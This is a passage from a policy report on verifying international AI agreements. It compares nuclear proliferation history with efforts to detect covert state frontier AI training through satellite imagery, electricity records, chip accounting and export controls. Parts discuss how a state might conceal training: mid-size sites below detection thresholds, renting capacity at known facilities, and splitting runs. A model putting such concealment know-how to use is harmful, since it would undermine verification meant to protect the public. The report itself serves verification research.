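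The CIA recruited one of Khan's main suppliers in about 2000. British and American officials then had to choose between closing the network down and watching it to learn who else was buying. They watched for about three years and secretly sabotaged some of the equipment on its way to customers. Hansen gives British and American intelligence much of the credit for ending Khan's trade, but notes that a lot of nuclear technology reached his customers during the delay.

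In March 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, secretly offered to negotiate with Britain over his weapons programmes. The talks were still going on that October, when German and Italian authorities stopped a German-owned ship, the BBC China, on its way to Libya and found crates of centrifuge parts. Within two weeks Libya let the first Western experts in, and in December it publicly gave up the programmes. Hansen thinks Gaddafi had probably already decided to repair his relations with the West, and that the seizure showed him he could no longer hide what he had. Some people instead credit Libya's decision to the invasion of Iraq, which also began in March.

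### South Africa's bomb

South Africa did not violate the NPT by building nuclear weapons, because it did not join the treaty until July 1991. International safeguards covered its research reactor and its nuclear power station, but not the plant where it enriched uranium for weapons.

South Africa's government says it first became interested in nuclear explosives for civil engineering, which the United States was then promoting. Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on a device in 1974, the same year that US intelligence estimated that a South African weapons programme was unlikely. As the country's white-minority government became more isolated, the aim changed from engineering to deterrence.

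In July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet government told the United States, which had apparently missed them, and both governments pressed South Africa to stop. South Africa called off the test but continued the programme. It finished its first device in 1979 and eventually had six. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990 but did not disclose them publicly until March 1993, after they had all been destroyed.

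Sources disagree about how surprising South Africa's nuclear arsenal was. Hansen says it surprised American intelligence, and RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) says the world did not know about the weapons until the announcement. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, calls the programme covert but "highly-suspected" and denies that the news was a major shock. Pabian had followed the programme for the US Department of Energy for more than 20 years, so he knew the evidence well but also had a professional reason to think that analysts had not missed much. Declassified papers partly support him, showing that the CIA correctly estimated in 1977 that South Africa would be able to make enough uranium for several bombs a year. Outsiders knew that South Africa could build a bomb and probably wanted one, but they did not know how many it had.

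After the announcement, the IAEA had to check that South Africa had not kept any material back. It treated the enrichment plant's records like a set of accounts, in which the uranium-235 that went in had to equal the uranium-235 that came out. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* illustrates the method with a plant that takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium and produces 4 kg of weapons-grade uranium and 996 kg of waste, known as depleted uranium. In terms of uranium-235, the balance is

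7.1 kg in = 3.6 kg in the product + 3.5 kg in the waste.

Suppose the waste contains 4.0 kg of uranium-235. The plant could then have made only about 3.4 kg of weapons-grade material, and an inspector who trusted the recorded waste figure would think more than half a kilogram was missing. Something like this happened in South Africa, where the waste held much more uranium-235 than the plant's accounts showed. The IAEA could explain an apparent gap by measuring samples of the waste.

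The IAEA's final uncertainty about South Africa's declared stock was less than 25 kg, or about 5 percent. That is close to the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb. South Africa opened its sites, supplied its records and let inspectors interview former staff, so inspectors are unlikely to do much better in a less cooperative country.

### How good has intelligence been?

Hansen, who helped to write US intelligence estimates on nuclear weapons, says they have been "on target more often than not". Bowen and colleagues, introducing a set of academic studies, report that the United States has more often been wrong than right. They disagree partly because Hansen is referring to assessments of a programme's current state, while the academic studies looked at predictions of when a country could build a bomb. It is easier to notice that a country is enriching uranium than to forecast when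 its engineers will solve their problems.

American analysts both underestimated and overestimated foreign nuclear programmes. In the 1980s they thought Israel had 20 to 30 nuclear weapons, until Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper evidence in 1986 that suggested 100 to 200. In 1982 they predicted that Pakistan could have 10 to 20 weapons by the end of 1986, but it had barely one in 1987. They also suspected Brazil of wanting a weapons option, but newer Brazilian evidence suggests that its leaders wanted advanced technology, not a bomb.

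India learned to hide its preparations for nuclear tests from American intelligence, which had spotted them in 1982 and 1995. Both times, India backed down after diplomatic pressure or the threat of it. When India did test in 1998, American officials first learned of the explosions from CNN. Indian engineers had buried cables, camouflaged the site and worked at night, and Indian officials had assured American diplomats that no test was planned.

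The RAND study, a doctoral dissertation from RAND's graduate school, compares India in 1998 with Iraq and South Africa. In each case American officials knew that the country wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but did not know how its research was going. Each government ran an organised deception for years with the help of thousands of people, which is a good reason to doubt the common belief that a secret known to thousands must soon leak. The dissertation recommends that analysts look for signs of long-term deception, such as patterns in how a state explains its activities, and then decide where to collect more evidence.

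Analysts often need a human source to explain satellite images. US satellites had watched a building at al-Kibar in Syria since 2001, but its disguise made it look ordinary, and American officials doubted that it was a reactor. A video taken secretly inside helped to convince the Israelis, who bombed it in September 2007. The National Academies think a human source is also the surest way to find hidden stocks of weapons. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads, and detectors pick up their radiation only within about 100 metres, or less with shielding. Factories are much easier to find than finished weapons. Similarly, the large data centre needed to train an AI model is easier to find than the trained model, which fits on a few storage drives.

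The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014) that the tools for finding small or undeclared nuclear programmes were inadequate or, more often, did not exist. It said the United States was "not yet organized or fully equipped" for monitoring. Existing methods had grown out of Cold War treaties, under which inspectors counted large missiles at known sites. The board wanted agencies to start with clues such as purchases, finances and the movements of particular people, then point satellites and other scarce equipment at whatever looked suspicious.

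The board set a demanding standard, since it wanted to detect as little as one bomb's worth of material. Its evidence is also old, because it finished gathering information in October 2011. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) found that the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons had since taken significant steps to maintain its monitoring skills.

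### The mistake over Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The most serious error in this record was the belief in an Iraqi weapons programme that did not exist. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998, and by 2002 Western governments were relying on satellite images, defectors and reports from friendly intelligence services. In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

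The claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme relied partly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed, but still believed that Iraq had restarted the programme. The State Department's analysts were the most cautious. Even so, Secretary of State Colin Powell included the tubes when he presented the case for war to the Security Council in February 2003. He also used claims from "Curveball", an Iraqi informant run by German intelligence, although some American officials already doubted the informant's reliability.

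Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. They visited sites that intelligence services had recommended and found no banned weapons, and the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

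Iraq's earlier success at hiding its programme helped cause this mistake. Analysts knew that Saddam Hussein had deceived inspectors before, so they could explain an empty building as good concealment, and no inspection could prove them wrong. Politics made the mistake worse, since the Bush administration wanted evidence for a policy it had already chosen, and some intelligence officials played down information it would not welcome.

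In 2003, weapons inspectors in Iraq got closer to the truth than the intelligence services did, which is a strong argument for giving inspectors access and time. Inspection protects innocent states from false accusations as well as exposing guilty ones. A government that relies on intelligence alone has no such check on its suspicions, and secret AI work could arouse equally strong suspicions.

American analysts were more careful afterwards. In 2007, after checking whether the new evidence might be a trick, they announced that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003. Some European governments thought Iran had probably continued. The announcement badly weakened the case for bombing Iran, though Iran was still enriching uranium openly at Natanz.

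### The programmes nobody found

All the programmes in the table eventually came to light, so they cannot show how many others stayed hidden. They also make hiding look harder than it is. Suppose 20 secret programmes start in the same year and each has a 5 percent chance of exposure every year. On average, a programme will stay hidden for 20 years. After 30 years, about 16 will have come to light, after an average of only 12 years. A historian who knew only about those 16 would conclude that programmes stay hidden for little more than half as long as they really do.

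These numbers are invented, but the bias is real, and programmes in large, stable states are probably more likely to stay hidden. The Iraqi, Soviet and South African programmes came to light because Iraq lost a war, the Soviet Union collapsed and South Africa's government was preparing to give up power. The United States and China, the states most able to build a secret frontier model, are not in any of these situations.

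Despite this bias, a large nuclear arsenal that nobody even suspects is unlikely, because a state that wants its weapons to deter an enemy eventually has an interest in revealing them, and a nuclear test is very hard to hide. Small programmes, abandoned ones and biological ones are much more likely to be missing from the record. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that nobody outside knew what Russia's three closed military laboratories had been doing since 1992. The laboratories might still have been developing weapons, or they might have stopped.

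### What changed afterwards

The discoveries in Iraq and North Korea led the IAEA to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997. States can add it to their safeguards agreements, and more than 140 have brought it into force. Besides its nuclear material, a state under the protocol must declare other parts of its nuclear programme, including uranium mines, related research, and factories that make centrifuge parts. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment, which helps inspectors spot buyers with undeclared plants.

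Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to enter any building on a declared nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice. Had it applied to Iraq, the government could not lawfully have kept them out of the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can also visit certain places elsewhere to resolve doubts about a declaration, and can take samples of dust and soil that may contain traces of undeclared work. They still cannot go anywhere at any time. The state may restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets, and inspectors need some reason to pick one warehouse out of thousands.

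That reason often comes from a member state's intelligence. Even China gave the IAEA information about Iran, according to diplomats quoted in 2008. Other governments withhold intelligence for fear of exposing their sources, and the agency complained that Israel and the United States had not told it about the Syrian reactor in time. Intelligence agencies can also get too involved. In Iraq during the 1990s, US intelligence officers took part in some UN inspections, which gave Iraqi officials some reason to fear that the inspectors were choosing bombing targets. Hans Blix, who later led the inspectors there, thought the officers' involvement had damaged the inspections' credibility.

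The protocol's greatest weakness is that states can refuse it. Iran signed it in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until early 2006, so it was not applying the protocol when the Qom plant was revealed. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said in 2007 that without the protocol his agency could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear work. Iran applied it again from 2016 to 2021 under a deal with six major powers.

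The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. Its members spent six years negotiating one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would risk exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

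## Could a secret frontier training programme go unnoticed?

Rival governments would probably notice a data centre big enough to train a frontier model today, because it uses as much electricity as a small city and has to get rid of that energy as heat. They would find it much harder to learn what the chips inside were doing.

### A frontier run in numbers

Suppose a state wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It has 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it keeps them at 40 percent of that speed. The run takes

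5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds ≈ 145 days.

With 10,000 chips the same run takes about four years, by which time other developers would have moved far ahead.

The 100,000 chips alone draw about 70 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total at about 150 MW, including the rest of the servers and the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a total of about 130 MW. At 150 MW, the site would use as much electricity as roughly 125,000 American homes.

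The hardware would cost about $4.5 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar spent on H100s buys 22 billion operations a second. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes a data centre of similar size in Virginia, with the capacity of 88,000 H100s and an estimated cost of $3.1 billion. Its computing equipment uses about 82 MW.

Some of the example's assumptions favour the secret programme. For instance, it assumes that nothing breaks. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Teague and colleagues. The example also leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts, and any further training afterwards.

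A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP may also be too small to reach the frontier now. Outside estimates suggest that some of the largest models of 2025 used about that much training compute, but leading developers rarely publish the figure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that training compute had doubled every six months over the past decade. If that has continued, newer models have used several times more. For a run four times as large, the state would need 100,000 H100s for 580 days or 400,000 for 145 days.

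### What satellite photographs show

Satellites can photograph the equipment that a building full of chips needs, though not the chips themselves. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the usual features of sites with at least 50 to 100 MW: large halls with flat, pale roofs, a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans several feet across. A warehouse can be just as big, but it usually has lorries and loading bays around its edges instead.

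Cooling equipment is the most useful clue because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the site consumes. The estimates are precise enough to tell a very large site from a medium one. The real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. For Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis, the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

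Satellite images can sometimes show whether a site is running. Epoch AI judged that one of the buildings in Chester was operating because its cooling fans appeared as coloured smears in the image. Satellites often record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so the blades of a spinning fan appear in a slightly different position in each colour.

Finding an unknown data centre in photographs is harder than following a known one. In May 2024, images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. Nobody had announced a data centre there, and the yards could have been for almost anything. That October, the company Khazna said it was building a 100 MW data centre on the site.

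Once analysts knew what Khazna was building, they could check its claims. The company announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. FAS found that the foundations were still unfinished on 3 April and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but its announcement was a poor guide to the building's progress.

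A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from idea to working site, so foreign analysts would have a long time to spot one. They can learn most during construction, when the layout of the foundations may show how many rows of equipment the building will hold. The outside changes much less after the building is finished.

By November 2025, Epoch AI had located data centres with about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The group had concentrated on the largest sites and was still expanding its search, so the other 85 percent was not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists permits, company statements and satellite images as its most useful sources. A secret site in a closed country would have no public paperwork, but an intelligence agency has better satellites than a small research group and can also use spies.

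### Electricity records

Most shops and offices use less electricity at night, while a data centre uses nearly the same amount around the clock. A utility company's records can show this pattern even if the building looks ordinary. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have similar patterns. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, the largest of which can use up to 500 MW.

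Analysts can check large candidate sites one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. They warn that this is probably too low, because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. The same source estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity, so electricity use alone would identify very few of these smaller data centres.

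A government can order its own utilities to hand over their records, which makes this method useful for detecting a training run that a company is hiding within the country. A rival government cannot count on seeing those records, because a state-run programme could keep them classified.

Grid records also miss electricity that a data centre generates for itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring off-grid generation as well, but notes that a state might be able to produce substantial power covertly. Large generators can be conspicuous, though. An aerial photograph of xAI's Colossus data centre in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the permits offered to the company covered only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

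### Counting the chips

Because so few companies make frontier chips, analysts can also estimate total production fairly well and then try to work out who bought the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

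A million untraced chips would be enough for ten sites like the one in the worked example, but that figure is an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, not an estimate of how many are. Many of them are probably spread in small numbers across companies that researchers haven't yet listed. Even for traced chips, researchers usually know who owns them but not which building they are in.

Illegal chip sales make the count less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Court cases and press investigations directly support only the bottom of the range, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. These figures are not evidence that the chips went to the military, and Chinese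 AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to want them.

Analysts do not agree on how much computing capacity China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and tries two methods, adding up the chips that China could have bought or made and working out how many its companies need to train and run their models. If the two totals differed by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, a secret programme could account for the difference, but so could ordinary errors in the estimates.

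AI Futures Project has estimated how many chips China could divert before an international agreement on AI took effect, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures assume that China starts a year ahead and that the United States enforces its policies competently, and they don't account for the chance that someone later finds the project. The group describes its uncertainty as substantial, and its members had quite different intuitions about covert projects.

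That many chips could complete the run in the worked example in about ten days. But developers elsewhere would have around a hundred times as much computing capacity and could use it to advance the frontier. The hidden programme might be dangerous, but it might not keep up unless it had much better methods or the agreement slowed everyone else.

### Money, suppliers and people

A $4.5 billion purchase is hard to hide from the people who approve the money and supply the equipment, but easier to hide from everyone else because it would be only about 4 percent of US intelligence spending in the 2024 fiscal year. Foreign analysts who cannot read the budget may still learn something from the suppliers. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using suppliers' public statements and private records to look for undeclared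 sites.

Each of these clues is weak alone, so some researchers want to combine them, as banks do when they look for money laundering. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, proposes collecting procurement notices, trade records, building permits, electricity data, job advertisements and satellite images in one place. It describes a tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. This approach would work best in countries that publish such records, where a large secret project would already be hardest to hide.

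Technicians know which chips arrived and researchers know what the model is supposed to do, so they can reveal information that photographs cannot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as verification methods, and judges that governments could have such methods ready within a year. Large training runs need technicians to reseat cables and replace failed parts, so knowledge of the programme cannot stay within a small group of scientists.

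Many employees may still know only what their own jobs require, as the staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme did. An electrician at a data centre has little reason to know whether the chips are training a language model or analysing intercepted phone calls. Analysts could also watch for AI researchers who suddenly stop publishing or move to an obscure institute, but people do either for many other reasons.

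### How small a site can analysts find?

The table shows how long the run in the worked example would take at sites of different sizes. The last two columns give Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of how easily outsiders could find such a site if nobody tried to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling equipment outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
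| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | 145 days | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | High |
| 10,000 | 10 to 15 MW | 4 years | Cooling towers, unusual for a building of this size | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1.5 MW | 40 years | Similar to a hospital's or supermarket's | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.15 MW | 400 years | Ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The sites that satellites are most likely to miss are currently far too small to train a frontier model on their own. A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that analysts can reliably find, would need four years for a training run that the leading developers could finish in weeks.

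There is little evidence for where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10 MW comes from one openly available classifier, a program by Joshua Clymer for recognising data centres in satellite images. By their account, it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

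A detection program can find every large data centre in a sample and still be hard to use in a real search, because it may also flag ordinary buildings. If it wrongly flags one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and analysts would have to rule out each one with other evidence. This is manageable for an agency searching a few suspicious regions, but a heavy workload for one searching a whole continent every month.

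Better chips will let developers do more computing in smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* estimates that a data centre in New York state has 20,000 H100-equivalents and that its equipment uses 16 MW. At that ratio, a 10 MW site could hold about 12,500. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a 10 MW site could hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents in three years. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, though frontier developers would benefit from both trends too.

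Satellite searches are also less useful if a developer spreads one training run across many smaller data centres, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that developers are getting better at this. The project would need just as many chips in total, and probably more people to run them, so chip records or whistleblowers could still expose it.

### When a state tries to hide the site

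The table assumes that the state is not trying to hide its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They did not test any concealment methods and describe the subject as under-investigated. Their conclusion is about how little outsiders can prove and is weak evidence that such sites exist.

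A hidden site in the middle of the range, with 50,000 H100-equivalents, could finish the training run in the worked example in about 290 days. This is the most worrying of the calculated cases because the run is large enough to matter and the site might escape detection. The state would still have to buy the chips, build the site and keep its staff quiet for two or three years, and a slip in any of these efforts could reveal the programme to its rivals.

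Methods for detecting underground construction might reveal that a state was digging, but they may not show whether it was building a data centre. Teague and colleagues found underwater data centres a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. The researchers could not rule out this option for a rich state willing to accept high costs and long delays.

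*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Satellite photographs need none, which makes them a natural first step against a hostile government. Aircraft provide closer views from better angles, but a state can refuse to let them into its airspace. Inspectors could settle many of the remaining doubts about a building if the state let them in.

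### A known site with a secret purpose

A state may not need to hide its data centre. The National Security Agency's large data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, has been public knowledge for more than a decade. Press reports put its capacity at 65 MW, enough to run about 43,000 H100s at 1.5 kW each. That many chips could finish the run in the worked example in about eleven months. There is no public evidence that the NSA has filled the site with such chips, but overhead images would not show whether it had.

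Even at commercial sites, outsiders often do not know who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents. Google owns the site, and Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the likely user but labels this "speculative". Cloud companies also rent computing capacity to AI developers, sometimes under secret contracts. A defence ministry could rent capacity at a well-known commercial site in the same way, and an analyst counting data centres would not detect it.

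A site's total capacity also does not show that it can handle one large training run, which needs chips working together over a fast network. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre, whether or not they are connected. A site with 200,000 chips might therefore train one very large model, or run existing models for millions of customers.

Knowing who built a data centre isn't enough to establish its purpose. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) found that 88 of 856 organisations involved in China's data centre construction had ties to the military, the defence industry or organisations under sanctions. Strider sells intelligence about foreign business risks, and SCSP is an American think tank focused on competition with China, so both have reasons to look closely for such ties. The finding gives analysts a list of organisations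 to examine further, but companies with military customers, including many of the biggest American cloud companies, may build mostly civilian data centres.

Unusual claims about a site can be more informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that says it is spending $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. That would be strange but possible, and a rival would have good reason to ask for proof. The owner of an openly military site may not offer any explanation, and no current treaty obliges it to.

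A legislature or a foreign government may know where an exempt programme's data centre is, how much electricity it uses and roughly what it cost, and still not know whether the military is training a frontier model there. Better satellites would not help much. Outsiders would need information from inside, such as records of how the chips had been used or testimony from people who worked there.

### Why uranium leaves better evidence

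*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the nuclear agency's methods with those that AI agreements might use. An important difference is what the work leaves behind. Enrichment changes uranium's mixture of isotopes, and tiny particles of the material settle on floors and equipment. Inspectors can wipe those surfaces and measure the isotopes in a laboratory to learn how highly the uranium was enriched.

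Physical traces can also be misleading. In 2003 inspectors at Natanz in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA later concluded that most of them had probably come from Pakistan on second-hand centrifuge parts. But the particles gave the agency something specific to investigate, and Iran had to explain them.

Training a model does not change the chips in a comparable way. They consume electricity and give off heat whether they are used to train a language model, forecast the weather or design an aircraft. The owner can put them to another use within minutes of the run ending. The software may keep detailed records, but the owner can delete or alter them. The trained model is the best evidence of the run, and a state can easily move it elsewhere.

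A frontier training programme is easier to find than a small uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on a few hundred kilowatts or less, while a 150 MW data centre uses hundreds of times as much electricity. The supply of advanced AI chips is also much more concentrated than the supply of natural uranium, which many countries can mine. But an inspector who arrives after the training run has finished may have much less to examine than one who visits an enrichment plant.

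## How far do export controls limit a rival state?

Export controls reduce the total computing power that a rival state can buy, but they probably can't stop it from gathering enough chips for one large secret training run. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules, says they limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". The controls therefore target other countries' military programmes, while the EU AI Act exempts military programmes.

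### What the controls cover

A company needs a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip is fast enough. BIS measures speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

A chip needs an export licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some slower chips also need one if they have a high performance density, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) defines as TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this second test, a company could replace one fast chip with several small ones that each stayed under the limit.

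AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China has struggled to make enough of it. BIS added this memory to the controls in December 2024. The new rules aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

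Controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to replace the chips it cannot buy. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. In his testimony to a House committee, *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire calls the controls on chips and chipmaking machines one of the United States' most powerful tools in its technological competition with China.

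BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that Americans need a licence to supply. It added China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015 because of the university's work on supercomputers and related nuclear activities. In July 2025 the American company Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of chip design tools to the university between 2015 and 2021, and paid about $213 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Moving work to an unlisted company has also been an easy way around the list. Huawei, a listed Chinese technology company, sold its Honor business to a government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly transferred some research teams with it. Honor could then deal with American suppliers again.

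TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, where US law would not normally apply. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign factory that uses American technology, software or machines needs an American licence to sell certain goods to restricted buyers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign chipmakers. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended it to more chipmaking machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so few fall outside the rule.

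### The changes since October 2022

Under the first version of the controls, a chip needed a licence only if it was fast and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then offered China the A800 and H800, which were basically the same chips with slower connections.

In October 2023, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the controls on chipmaking machines. At the same time, BIS dropped the connection-speed test for chips and began considering performance density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory. Fast memory matters more for running a model than for training it, so the H20 was more useful to Chinese companies than one would expect from its TPP.

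| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Rules for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | No licence needed until April 2025; sales approved in August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | BIS normally refused until January 2026, then began to decide case by case |
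| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | BIS normally refuses |

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports worldwide. It exempted 18 close allies and limited how much computing power companies could send to most other countries. BIS would still normally refuse exports to a group of countries that included China and Russia. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS kept its general powers under export law, and in June 2026 the Commerce Secretary was still able to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

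The Trump administration began requiring licences for H20 exports in April 2025 and approved sales in August, on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute forbids BIS from charging for licences.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which excludes the newer Blackwell chips. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch. The seller must certify that the sale does not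 break the rules against military use. BIS can check that certificate against the buyer's paperwork, but it has had trouble inspecting buyers in China.

### The rules in December 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how a new rule reversed much of that advice.

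Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. The rule also applies if the data centre's customer has a Chinese parent or is from Russia, Iran or another country under an American arms embargo. It also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

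The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 750 H100s, the training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example would take more than 50 years. A Chinese developer could try to stay under the limit by renting from several data centres, but the rule adds their capacity together if the sites share work over a network.

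The same rule formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule and required licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

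The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement inside the government, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

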